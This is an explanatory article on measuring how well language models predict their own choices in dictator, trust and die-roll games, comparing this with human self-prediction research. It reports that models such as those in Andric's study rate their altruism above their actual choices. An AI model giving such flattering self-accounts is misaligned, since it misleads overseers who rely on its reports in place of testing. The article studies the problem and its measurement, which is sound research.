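# How accurately language models forecast their own choices in moral and economic games

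## What is a self-forecast, and how is its accuracy scored?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A self-forecast is a model's prediction of its own choice in a specified situation, such as how much of ten dollars it would give to a stranger or whether it would lie for a bonus. To check the forecast, a researcher puts the same model into that situation in a separate conversation and compares its choice with its prediction.

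Blandfort and Pawar (2026) note in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioral tests cover only a small part of the settings a deployed model may meet, so developers may want to rely on the model's own account of what it would do. If such accounts are accurate, asking the model is an easy substitute for testing it. If their errors mostly flatter the model, asking will reassure people in the very cases they should have tested.

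Economic games suit the comparison well because each game records behavior as a number. Economists have used them since the 1990s to observe generosity and trust in people, so there are enough human results to serve as a benchmark.

### The dictator game, the trust game and the die roll

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player. The second player cannot refuse or retaliate, so economists interpret giving as generosity or a sense of fairness rather than as a tactic. A purely selfish player keeps everything. People give away about 28 percent on average, according to Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) uses this average as its human benchmark.

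In the trust game, a "trustor" receives, say, ten dollars and sends any part of it to a "trustee". The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then returns as much or as little as they like. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and a trustor who foresees this sends nothing. Real players usually send and return some money. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports the averages from that meta-analysis as 50 percent of the endowment sent and 37 percent of the available money returned. In its own representative samples from six countries, 7,236 participants sent 60 percent and returned 34 percent on average. The best predictor of how much they sent was how much they gave in a dictator game, so a forecast of the amount sent is partly a forecast of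 generosity.

Researchers calculate the percentage returned from different base amounts, so the figures need careful reading. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports that trustees in the original 1995 experiment returned about 90 percent of the amount invested. That is only 30 percent of the tripled sum, though it sounds far more trustworthy than 37 percent. Kovacs and colleagues also gave the trustee ten units at the start and counted them as available to return. Under their rules, a trustee who receives 30 on an investment of 10 and sends back 10 has returned 100 percent of the investment, 33 percent of the tripled sum and 25 percent of the money at hand. A model that forecasts "I would return a third" may be right or badly wrong, depending on which amount the percentage is based on.

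The usual test of honesty is a die roll that only the participant can see. The participant reports the number, and the experimenter pays more for a higher one. No single report proves a lie, but a fair die averages 3.5, so a group whose reports average well above that must contain some liars. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of reporting tasks and concluded that people lie "surprisingly little". The study's website puts die rolls and coin flips on one scale, from −1 (everyone reports the worst-paid outcome) to +1 (everyone reports the best-paid one), with 0 for a group that tells the truth. The average report is 0.234, so people pass up about three quarters of what they could gain by lying. On a six-sided die whose pay rises evenly with the number, this corresponds to an average report of about 4.1.

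The die-roll task has to be changed for a language model, which has no die to roll. The researcher either writes the outcome into the prompt (the text the model receives) or lets the model call a tool that produces it. Either way, the researcher can know the true number in every run, which makes lying easier to measure because each lie can be counted. But the human task depends on the roll being private, and here that privacy is only a claim in the prompt, which the model may or may not act on.

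### A model's choice is a distribution of answers

Experimenters usually have many people play a dictator game once each, but they can run a single model through the same game a thousand times, with no memory of earlier runs. The model's answers often differ between runs, so researchers summarize its choice as an average, such as the mean share given, or a rate, such as how often it lied.

To see how much a model's giving depends on the prompt, Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral wordings of the dictator game and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model in each setting. They also varied the amount of money, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message). Across eight models the most common result was an even split, well above the human figure of 28 percent. The DeepSeek and Claude models they tested hardly moved from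 it, but others moved a great deal. The long system prompt that DeepSeek uses in its own product made several models more generous, including models from other companies. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away more when the unit was written "BTC" than when it was written "Bitcoin", and more when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share of larger sums. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier, but we still can't say how much a model gives without specifying the wording.

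The question also has no answer until someone fixes the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favors its most likely next word. Near zero, the model picks that word nearly every time. At 1.0, it draws words in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. Einwiller and colleagues used 1.0. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, used 0.05 for their trust games because they wanted results that others could reproduce. This choice can change the results greatly. Suppose a model's decision depends on a single word, and at temperature 1.0 it gives half in 60 percent of runs and nothing in the other 40. At 0.05, the same model gives half in more than 99.9 percent of runs, which raises its average gift from 30 percent to almost 50.

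Many recent models can write out a chain of thought before they answer, and Blandfort and Pawar found that turning this on changed the behavior they were trying to predict. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question with reasoning on that it refused with reasoning off. They therefore treat each reasoning setting as a separate identity and score its forecasts only against behavior under the same setting.

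Refusals raise a similar but smaller problem. Einwiller and colleagues let the models answer freely, had each model reduce its own answer to a split of the money, and dropped refusals and unusable answers from the count. That rule is sensible for measuring generosity, but it can exclude outcomes that a model forecast. A model that declines to play in a fifth of its runs may have reasonably forecast that it would sometimes decline, so whoever scores the forecast has to decide beforehand how to treat such runs.

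### When is "what would you do?" a forecast?

Saying you would give half in a dictator game costs nothing, but giving away half of ten real dollars costs you five. Kovacs and colleagues, who paid each participant for one randomly drawn game, give the standard reason for preferring paid games to surveys, which is that people have less cause to depart from their true preferences when money is at stake. Johnson and Mislin found that the amount people send in a trust game varies with the details of payment and with whether the other player is real or simulated.

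In an experiment by Einwiller and colleagues, one prompt tells the model to assume it has ten dollars and to decide how to distribute them between itself and a participant. No real money is involved, and the supposed forecast question, "what would you do if you had ten dollars to divide?", is nearly the same text. One can reasonably hold that the forecast question is just another play of the game. Agreement between the answers would then show that the model is consistent across two wordings, but would not show whether it can predict its own choices. A stronger objection is that both answers are only talk, and that playing a game in text never counts as conduct.

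I think the worry is justified for the bare question, but a better question can address it. The two answers count as a forecast and a choice when the researcher asks for them under certain conditions.

The forecast and the choice have to come from separate conversations. If the model forecasts "half" and then plays with that forecast still in its prompt, it may give half to stay consistent with its own text. Mannekote and colleagues elicited their models' expectations separately from the game. In a different experiment, they gave a model its own stated expectation before it played.

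The forecast should also require an answer that playing the game does not, such as a rate. Blandfort and Pawar ask their models, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take the action in question. A model that answers "60" makes a claim about the distribution of its choices, which a single play of a dictator game, for example, cannot express.

Finally, the choice has to have an effect. At a minimum, a program reads the number, moves the money in the game's accounts and passes the result to the other player, who responds. In a richer setting, the model acts through tools. One of the tests that Blandfort and Pawar use makes the model an airline's service agent with working access to a reservation database, and counts a violation only when the model makes a change that the airline's policy forbids. This is better evidence against the complaint that models only talk. Most work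 on money games meets only the minimum, so it is fair to give its "choices" less weight.

Self-report ratings and moral judgments resemble forecasts and are often used in their place. On a self-report scale, a model rates sentences about itself, such as "I keep my word". Such ratings can carry information about behavior. When Kovacs and colleagues asked people to rate from 0 to 10 whether most people can be trusted, the answers correlated with how much the same people sent in the trust game. But a rating of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular number of dollars, so we can't measure how far it overshoots. A moral judgment is about how much a person ought to give, so someone who thinks giving half is right but keeps 80 percent has not made a forecasting error. A model asked for a forecast may give a moral judgment instead, which is presumably why one version of Blandfort and Pawar's prompt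 asks for how the model would actually act, rather than for what the asker might want to hear.

How much the forecaster sees also matters. If a question describes a dictator game only in general terms, the model has to imagine the wording, and Gemini's response to "BTC" shows how much the wording can matter. Blandfort and Pawar therefore ask for forecasts both from a bare description and from the exact text on which they measured the model. When a forecast from the description alone fails, the model may lack self-knowledge or may have pictured a different game. Showing the model the exact text rules out the second explanation.

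Role-play studies need a separate caution because the model's forecast is about a character. Mannekote and colleagues gave their models invented people to play, each with an age, an education and a personality. They first asked a model how such people would behave, then had it play them. The study is still useful here because the same model makes both the forecast and the choice.

### Bias, absolute error, correlation and the noise ceiling

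For each of *n* games, a researcher has a forecast *f* of a model's choice and the measured choice *c*, both as percentages given away.

Signed bias is the average of *f* − *c*, and it shows the direction of the error. If a model gives less than it forecast, the bias is positive. Where giving is the admirable act, this is an idealizing bias, an error in the flattering direction. People commonly err this way about themselves. A flattering forecast of one's own lying is too low, so for lies an idealizing bias is negative. Blandfort and Pawar mostly study harmful acts, so self-flattery appears in their results as a negative number.

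Mean absolute error is the average distance between *f* and *c*, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel.

Correlation (Pearson's *r*, from −1 to +1) measures whether forecasts and choices rise and fall together across the games, not how close they are to each other. A model that overstates its generosity by the same 20 points in every game still has a perfect correlation.

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. A model plays five dictator games with different sums and recipients. The first row of the table shows the percentage of the sum it gives away in each game, and the second row shows its self-forecasts. The third row shows a baseline that predicts 38 percent, the model's true average, for every game.

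| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Signed bias | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured choice | 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | | | |
| Self-forecast | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 | +6 | 6 | 0.94 |
| Constant forecast | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 0 | 10.4 | undefined |

The self-forecast is right about the first two games and 10 points too high in each of the other three. That gives a bias of 30/5 = +6 and, since no error is negative, an absolute error of 6 as well. The correlation is 0.94 because the forecasts fall in nearly the same order as the choices. The constant forecast has no bias, but it misses by 10.4 points on average and is the same for a game in which the model gives half as for one in which it gives a fifth. Its correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the spread of the forecasts, which is zero. Such forecasts are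 common enough to need a rule, and Blandfort and Pawar give them a score of zero. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would abandon a correct answer after a user pushed back, it forecast 0 percent for every school subject on the list.

A model that splits evenly in every game and always forecasts an even split makes no error, but its correlation is also undefined, because its choices don't vary. Einwiller and colleagues found that the DeepSeek and Claude models they tested come close to this. For such models, only bias and absolute error are usable, and a table that lists correlations alone would either omit a perfect forecaster or score it zero.

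The scores above treat the choice as a single number, which can mislead when the choice varies between runs. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which gives half in 60 percent of runs and nothing in 40, forecasts "half". That is its most common choice, but its average gift is 30 percent, so by signed bias the forecast is 20 points too generous. A forecast of "30 percent" has no bias, but the model never gives that amount, and the forecast misses the actual gift by an average of 24 points per run, compared with 20 for "half". Neither forecast is simply better, because one gives the most common choice and the other gives the average. A study that asked this model for its most common choice and scored the answer against its average gift would report an idealizing bias created by the mismatch. The rate question avoids this problem, because a forecast of "half in 60 of 100 runs, otherwise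 nothing" specifies both the average and the most common choice.

Temperature can create the same illusion. Blandfort and Pawar collect their forecasts at temperature 0 and measure behavior with ordinary random sampling. They accept that this can shift the level of the predictions, but argue that it does not harm correlations, which compare orderings. That seems right, but claims about signed bias need more care because a shift in level can change the measured bias.

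The choices themselves are also noisy. With only ten runs, the measured average of the 60/40 model will typically land 7 or 8 points away from 30, so even a forecaster with perfect knowledge would seem to miss. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that such a forecaster could reach. To estimate it, Blandfort and Pawar use each measured rate and its number of runs to simulate two rounds of measurement, then check how well the rounds agree. They repeat this 300 times and take the square root of the average agreement, because both simulated rounds are noisy, whereas when a perfect forecast is compared with a measurement, only the measurement is noisy. A correlation of 0.4 under a ceiling of 0.8 means that the forecaster reached half of the highest possible correlation. Where the agreement between rounds falls below 0.5 (a ceiling of about 0.71), they discard the comparison, because a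 low score could reflect either a bad forecast or a bad measurement.

### Why a correct forecast can prove little

A model may correctly forecast that it will split ten dollars evenly. But most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested do the same, so anyone who had read their paper, or who merely expects chatbots to be fair-minded, could have made that forecast without knowing which model was about to play. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show that a model has privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own tendencies that an outside observer with the same data lacks. To test for privileged access, researchers have to compare the self-forecast with forecasts that don't draw on the model's self-knowledge.

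One such control is the generic-AI forecast. The researcher gives the same model the same question and information, but replaces "you" with capable AI agents in general. If the answers fit the model's conduct equally well, asking about "you" did not improve accuracy. However, a model asked about AI agents in general might still draw on self-knowledge by answering from its own dispositions. Blandfort and Pawar provide a relevant check by also scoring each model's answers against the measured behavior of all the other models. Answers that draw on self-knowledge should fit the model that gave them better than they fit the others.

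The cross-model baseline predicts a model's choice in each game from the average of what other models did there, without asking the model any questions. Suppose that in the five invented games the other models gave an average of 50, 45, 40, 35 and 25 percent. These averages predict our model's choices with a bias of +1, an absolute error of 3 and a correlation of 0.98, all better than the self-forecast's scores. Most of the self-forecast's correlation of 0.94 arises because every model gives more in some games than in others.

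Blandfort and Pawar use the same idea to estimate how much of a model's behavior is specific to that model. They divide the baseline's correlation by the noise ceiling, square the result and subtract it from 1. If the ceiling in the invented games were 0.99, the estimate would be about 3 percent. With so little specific to the model, failing to beat the baseline would be almost no evidence about its self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that the estimate depends on which models are in the pool, and they exclude other reasoning settings of the model under test, which would make the prediction too easy.

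Blandfort and Pawar do not require a self-forecast to beat the baseline, because the baseline rests on real measurements and the model has only a question to go on. They ask whether the self-forecast adds any accuracy once the baseline is already in the prediction. Added accuracy would not prove that the model knows something about itself, since it might just be judging the situation better than the baseline's pool predicts it, but a forecast that adds none gives no evidence of self-knowledge. In their test, which covered nine evaluations, the question about AI agents in general predicted conduct about as well as the question about "you".

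A self-forecast can therefore earn credit only in games where a model chooses differently from other models. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, kept more for itself than the other models in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games. If it had been asked beforehand how much it would keep, the safe answer of "half" would have been wrong. A forecast that it would keep more than other models would have been evidence that it knew something about itself.

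## How well do people forecast their own moral conduct?

Psychologists who compared people's forecasts of their own conduct with what they did found that people expect to behave more generously than they do. People's forecasts of their peers were more accurate.

Most people say they are more likely than their peers to do kind and selfless things. Epley and Dunning call this pattern logically and statistically suspect in *Feeling "holier than thou"* (2000). If every student in a class forecasts both her own conduct and that of the class, the two sets of forecasts describe the same group, so their averages should agree. When they disagree, students are either too charitable about themselves or too cynical about everyone else, and a survey can't show which. To find out, Epley and Dunning collected both forecasts and then measured what students did.

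### Daffodils, donations and a prisoner's dilemma

Each year, students at Cornell sell daffodils to raise money for the American Cancer Society. *Science Behind 'Holier-Than-Thou'* (Dye, 2010) reports that about a month before one sale, Epley asked about 250 students whether they would buy a daffodil and how many of their classmates would. According to *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013), 83 percent said they would buy one, and the students expected 56 percent of their peers to do so. When the researchers asked the class a few days after the sale, 43 percent said they had bought one. Some students may have claimed a purchase they never made, and some may have felt pressure to buy a flower after telling a researcher they would. Both effects would make the measured gap between prediction and behavior too small.

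Another experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray the other. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Dunning reports that 84 percent of participants said they would cooperate and that they expected 64 percent of others to, while 61 percent actually did.

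The donation experiment comes closest to the dictator game. Students earned $5 for taking part and could give some of it to charity. *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (Cornell University News Service, 2001) reports that students forecast they would give about half and that others would give about $1.80. Students who actually had the choice gave $1.53 on average, or 31 percent of the fee, which is close to the 28 percent that people give in dictator games.

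The news release also gives totals: charities received $19.89 and would have received $31.72 if the students had given what they forecast. Those totals imply an average self-forecast of about $2.44 and only about 13 students. In a group that small, one student giving the whole $5 instead of nothing would raise the average by 38 cents, more than the 27-cent gap between the forecast for peers and what they actually gave. So the experiment is better evidence that students overestimated their own giving than that they forecast their peers' giving accurately.

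In another experiment, students could do a slow, unpleasant task themselves, or take an easier one and assign the unpleasant one to either another student or a ten-year-old girl. Many predicted they would do the unpleasant task themselves, particularly to spare the girl. Most students who actually had to choose took the easier task, and they were as likely to leave the unpleasant one to the girl as to another student. The release gives no percentages for this experiment.

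Dunning also describes a voting study, which he credits to the same 2000 paper. Before a US presidential election, 90 percent of the eligible students in a large lecture class said they would vote. Each then gave another student a few facts about themselves, such as their interest in the election, and those peers predicted that 67 percent would vote. The actual turnout was 61 percent.

The table compares the four results that have figures. It gives donations as a percentage of the $5 fee and errors as forecast minus conduct, in percentage points.

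| Task | Self-forecast | Forecast of peers | Actual | Error about self | Error about peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83 | 56 | 43 | +40 | +13 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84 | 64 | 61 | +23 | +3 |
| Share of fee donated | 49 | 36 | 31 | +18 | +5 |
| Voting | 90 | 67 | 61 | +29 | +6 |

Forecasts for peers are also too generous in every row, but by much less. The size of the error in self-forecasts is less certain than its direction. For example, Dye's column reports a voting experiment with a self-forecast of 84 percent, a peer forecast of 67 percent and a turnout of 68 percent, which gives a smaller self-forecast error of 16 points.

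### Why people are better at predicting others

A base rate is how often people in general do something. If 43 percent of a class buys daffodils, 43 percent is the sensible starting forecast for any member of the class, including a student forecasting her own behavior. She should move away from it only as far as she has good evidence that she is unusual.

In their last two studies, Epley and Dunning found that participants used base rates fairly readily to predict other people but were unwilling to use them to predict themselves. On this account, a student who learns that most others kept their money will expect the next student to keep it too, but will still expect to give away half of her own. Epley and Dunning claim only that this explains part of the difference in accuracy.

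People predict their own conduct from their view of their own character rather than from the base rate. Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism". People accept that temptation and social pressure constrain others, but think their own conduct follows from their intentions. *A Mile in Moccasins*, an earlier study by Emily Balcetis and Dunning, found that people predict who will give to charity by judging character, but explain giving by the circumstances once they have faced the choice themselves.

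People make the same mistake outside morality. Buehler et al. (1994) found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but not how long other people's will. Thinking aloud, participants mostly described how the work would go and said little about how earlier work had gone. When the researchers told them to connect their past experience with the forecast, the optimism disappeared. This suggests that forecasters can go wrong by imagining the plan and leaving out the obstacles, even if they have no wish to look good. *On the psychology of self-prediction* describes such mental pictures as idealized and oversimplified, but it also offers a rival explanation, that people attend selectively to whatever supports the conclusion they prefer. Either process would produce an idealizing bias in someone who means well.

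People's self-knowledge does not predict their conduct well enough to justify ignoring the base rate. In one voting study that Dunning describes, people's forecasts of their own conduct had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did. This was only slightly higher than the 0.48 for forecasts by strangers who had received five pieces of information about them. These correlations measure how well the forecasts distinguish likelier voters from less likely ones, which people could do well even if they overestimated their chance of voting. Personality is also a weak guide to behavior in games. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of six economic games, including the dictator and trust games, and found average correlations between personality traits and conduct that ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. Even the highest of these accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in what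 people do.

Dunning grants that people know about their own doubts and anxieties, which others can't see. But this advantage does not seem to carry over to forecasts of their public acts.

### What people miss about their own circumstances

Balcetis and Dunning later tested whether people take the situation into account when forecasting their own conduct. They described an experiment in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces in front of one student or a group of three. People help less in groups, partly because each waits to see what the others do. Forecasters put their own chance of helping at roughly 90 percent in both cases. They put other students' chance at 72 percent when alone and 50 percent in a group. In the actual experiment, 50 percent of students helped when alone and 23 percent in a group.

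The forecasts for peers came close on the change, with a drop of 22 points against an actual 27, but they were too high by 22 points in one case and 27 in the other. So these forecasters understood how a group affects people better than how often people help. The self-forecasts missed both the change and the level, and were 67 points too high for the group. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes Balcetis and Dunning's conclusion that people "fail to realise, or choose not to realise" that what they know about others applies to them too. *Why can we predict other people's behavior more accurately than our own?* (2012), a post on the blog Bakadesuyo, quotes a summary of their work that describes the same pattern for gifts of money. Students expected circumstances to change how much their peers gave, though by less than they actually did, and expected no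 effect on themselves.

The Cornell task experiment shows the opposite error. Students forecast that their conduct would depend on whether the other person was a child, but it made no difference. Together, the two experiments suggest that people expect their conduct to depend only on the features of a situation that ought to matter morally.

A similar error can lead people to turn down useful help. Dunning describes a study by Derek Koehler and colleagues in which participants considered a service that would monitor their spending and send savings tips. They thought it would do almost nothing for them but would make other people 17 percent more likely to meet a budget. A random sample of participants assigned to the service was about 11 percent more likely to meet one.

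Not everyone overestimates their own moral conduct. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) compared people from cultures that stress personal autonomy with people from cultures that stress group ties. At a summer school on Mallorca, children forecast how many candies they would give to other children, and a week later the researchers asked them to donate. As Dunning recounts it, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave many fewer than they had forecast, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave as many as they had said. Both groups accurately forecast how much their peers would give.

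These later experiments each changed the task instead of repeating the original experiments. Dunning co-authored nearly all of the later ones. Most participants in the original experiments were students at one American university. The bias has run in the same direction across many tasks, but the estimate of its size in each task comes from a single sample.

### Is the gap only a statistical effect, or only talk?

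People can rate themselves above their peers even when they forecast their own behavior accurately. Suppose 90 percent of students would return a lost wallet, and each student correctly predicts whether she would. She knows less about her classmates, so she cautiously guesses that 70 percent of them would return it. The 20-point gap between the students' forecasts for themselves and for others then comes entirely from their lack of information about others. Moore and Small (2007) showed that such differences in information make people believe they are above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones. The effect shrinks when people receive accurate information about how others performed.

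This objection holds against studies that only ask people to compare themselves with others. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimating one's own performance from ranking oneself too high against others, and note that researchers often treat the two as one. Epley and Dunning measured overestimation directly by comparing people's forecasts with their conduct. Most of the error they found was in people's forecasts of their own behavior, so ignorance about peers cannot be the whole explanation.

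The objection still weakens the case for peer forecasts. Someone who knows little about other people will guess near the middle, and the rates of cooperation and voting happened to be near the middle too. In the jigsaw group, where the true rate was 23 percent, the forecast of 50 percent was far off. Peer forecasters can't have been guessing blindly, since they foresaw the effect of the group, but some of their accuracy may have come from the choice of tasks.

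A yes-or-no question can exaggerate people's errors about themselves because, like a question about a model's most common choice, it doesn't record how unsure the forecaster is. If each of the 83 percent who said yes had just over a 50 percent chance of buying, about 42 percent of the class would buy, close to the 43 percent that Epley and Dunning measured. Honest, well-calibrated students could therefore have produced the daffodil result, though only in this extreme case. The same explanation fits the prisoner's dilemma and voting results more easily. The jigsaw study avoids this problem because it asked for a likelihood, and forecasters gave themselves about a 90 percent chance of doing something that half of people or fewer did.

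The wording of the peer question also affects the forecast. In *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness*, Critcher and Dunning asked 91 Yale undergraduates about academic honesty. Students who estimated what percentage of a large group of students was honest answered 48 percent on average, while those who estimated the chance that one randomly selected student from that group was honest answered 62 percent. The two questions should have the same answer. Critcher and Dunning argue that people think of conscience when they picture an individual and of social pressure when they picture a population. A self-forecast is always about an individual, so a study that compares it with a forecast for "other students" mixes this effect with any difference between how people judge themselves and how they judge others.

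The suspicion that people merely say what sounds good is harder to test. One approach is to pay for accuracy. Simmons and Massey (2012) promised participants $5 or $50 for a correct prediction on a matter unrelated to moral conduct, and optimism persisted at $50, though they concede that a much larger sum might have removed it. Payment also works poorly for moral self-forecasts, because someone who predicts her own generosity can earn the $50 by giving the amount she forecast. The results from Mallorca are weak evidence against the suspicion, since a general wish to please the researcher should have inflated the Spanish children's forecasts too, but children from different countries may also differ in how much they want to please.

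Later work also complicates the claim that people see others clearly. Molnar and Heintz found that participants underestimated how often others would choose generously in a dictator game, whereas Epley and Dunning's participants slightly overestimated their peers. Participants' predictions also correlated with their own choices, so some people forecast others' behavior from their own. *Holier Than Thou?*, from Chicago Booth, reports experiments by Nadav Klein and Epley in which people saw themselves as less evil than others but not more virtuous. If so, people may flatter themselves more when they forecast lying and cheating than when they forecast giving.

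### Two questions for language models

The human findings raise two separate questions about a language model: whether its self-forecast is too flattering, and whether it forecasts people better than it forecasts itself. Answering the second requires measurements of human choices as well as the model's own. A model that correctly forecasts its own even splits may still badly misjudge how much people give. A model may also forecast people well and itself badly, because it can learn a great deal about human generosity from its training text without learning how it will act.

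## Do models give as much as they say they will?

Students in Epley and Dunning's study expected to give about half of a $5 fee but gave 31 percent. No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with a language model, asking how much it would give in a dictator game and then having it play. Andric's *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) came closest, comparing how altruistic 24 models claimed to be with how often they chose the altruistic option. On average, the models rated their altruism at 77.5 percent and chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time. Like the students, they overestimated their generosity, but the two percentages measure different things, so their difference doesn't clearly measure the size of the error.

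### Andric's altruism study

Andric tested models from nine providers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in the versions available in late 2025.

Andric wrote 17 scenarios to measure conduct, each with one option that serves the chooser and one that serves somebody else. In one, a friend has $100 and can keep or donate all of it. Others offer a choice between resting on a free Saturday and helping a neighbor move, swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help, or splitting $10 anonymously as $10/$0 and as $5/$5. The model had to answer with a single letter, so it could not hedge or explain. Andric ran each scenario three times at a temperature of 0.1, with the options in random order. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that favored the other person.

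To measure self-description, Andric had each model rate 15 statements from 1 to 7. Some concern its principles, such as giving moral weight to people who are not in the conversation, and others concern its habits, such as encouraging users to do small favors. Three statements express the opposite attitude, so Andric reversed their ratings, counting a 7 as a 1. The average rating was 5.65, which Andric converted to a percentage of the distance from 1 to 7, (5.65 − 1)/6, or 77.5 percent.

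Overall, the models' self-ratings exceeded their altruism in actual choices by 11.9 points (77.5 versus 65.6 percent), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.1 to 16.7. Eighteen of the 24 models rated themselves more than five points above their choices, five came within five points, and one rated itself far below. Choices ranged from 47.9 percent altruistic (Mistral Nemo) to 85.4 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and self-ratings from 45.2 percent (Llama 3.1 8B) to 92.2 percent (Mistral Large). The table gives the extremes and a few well-known models between them. Some gaps differ in the last digit because of rounding.

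| Model | Self-rating (%) | Altruistic choices (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.3 | 56.2 | +33.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 78.5 | 47.9 | +30.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.5 | 64.6 | +23.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.3 | 64.6 | +8.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6 | 77.1 | +5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 70.8 | +2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7 | 85.4 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2 | 62.5 | −17.3 |
| Average of all 24 | 77.5 | 65.6 | +11.9 |

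The figures for single models are less precise than they look. Seventeen scenarios run three times should give 51 answers, but most of the published rates fit a total of 48 (85.4 percent is 41 of 48), and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the only match is 15 of 31. At a temperature of 0.1, the three runs probably gave nearly identical answers, so most scores are close to a count over 16 scenarios, each worth about six percentage points. Andric calls a model well calibrated if its gap is five points or less, so a different answer to one scenario could move a model into or out of that group.

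Andric also had the models sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" as self-interest or other-interest. All 24 strongly linked the good words with concern for others, but the strength of the link didn't predict their choices (a correlation of 0.22, not significant). Andric adapted this task from a psychological test that times people's reactions, and acknowledges that the version for models is closer to a test of word associations.

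### Can a rating be subtracted from a rate of choices?

Andric's conversion turns positions on the rating scale into percentages, so a 7 becomes 100 percent and the neutral 4 becomes 50 percent. Treating 77.5 percent as a forecast assumes that a model with an average rating of 5.65 expects to pick the altruistic option in 77.5 percent of these particular scenarios. Nothing in the statements implies that. One of them is about encouraging the user to do a small favor that helps someone else a lot. A model can agree with it completely and still, without contradiction, advise a friend against donating all of the $100.

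The choice rate depends on Andric's scenarios. If the friend could keep the $100 or donate $10 of it, more models would presumably favor donating, and the gap between what models say and what they choose would shrink or reverse without any change in the models. A few scenarios also measure more than selfishness. Someone who tells a friend to wait for help instead of swimming out to a drowning stranger may be afraid that the friend will drown too. The confidence interval shows how much the average gap might vary with a different sample of models, but it doesn't account for the choice of scenarios.

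The models' self-ratings may also be high partly because models tend to agree with statements whatever they say. Andric lists a tendency to agree with flattering statements among the possible causes of the gap. Only three of the fifteen statements are reverse-scored, which is too few to cancel this effect. A model that answered 7 to every statement would score 7 on twelve of them and 1 on the three reversed ones, for an average of 87/15 = 5.8. That converts to 80 percent, higher than the models' average of 77.5 percent. Agreeableness can't be the whole cause, because thirteen models scored above 80 percent, which requires some disagreement with the reversed statements.

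Llama 3.1 8B, the one model that rated itself far below its conduct, illustrates the problem with units. Its 45.2 percent is a converted rating of 3.7, just under neutral. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model gave away an average of 46.4 percent in an ordinary dictator game with 100 units of money. Because one percentage is a converted rating and the other is a share of money, their closeness is a coincidence and doesn't show that Llama forecast its own giving to within about a point. The 17-point underestimate is unreliable for the same reason.

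Correlating self-ratings with choices avoids having to convert one into the other. Andric found a correlation of 0.36, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.66, which is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. As Andric points out, with 24 models the study had only about a 71 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The estimate also depends heavily on gpt-oss-120b, which rated itself low and chose selfishly more often than most. Without that model, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.24.

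The cross-model baseline, which predicts each model's altruism rate from the average of the other 23, is off by about 7 points, while the model's own rating is off by about 14. Part of the larger error comes from models' general tendency to overrate their altruism, but lowering every rating by 11.9 points to correct for this still leaves an average error of almost 9. This suggests that the average of other models would predict a new model's choices in Andric's scenarios better than its own self-description would.

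### Advising a friend and playing the game

Andric framed the choices as advice ("You are advising a friend...") to discourage the stock answers that models give about themselves, and acknowledges that the models were therefore recommending altruism to others, not choosing it for themselves. The framing still partly matches the scale, since many of its 15 statements are also about what the model encourages users to do. It is a bigger problem for testing whether a model gives what it says it would give, because several models are much less generous as advisers than as players.

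*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten openly available models on three versions of a dictator game. In the first, the model advised "Player A", who divides the money. In the second, it read the same third-person description but had to take Player A's role itself. In the third, the prompt addressed the model directly as the player. The researchers collected 120 answers per model, varying the size of the pot and whether the prompt asked for a reason. The table gives the percentage of the pot offered in each version, calculated from the paper's regression estimates for prompts that don't ask for a reason.

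| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Addressed as the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 47 | 34 |
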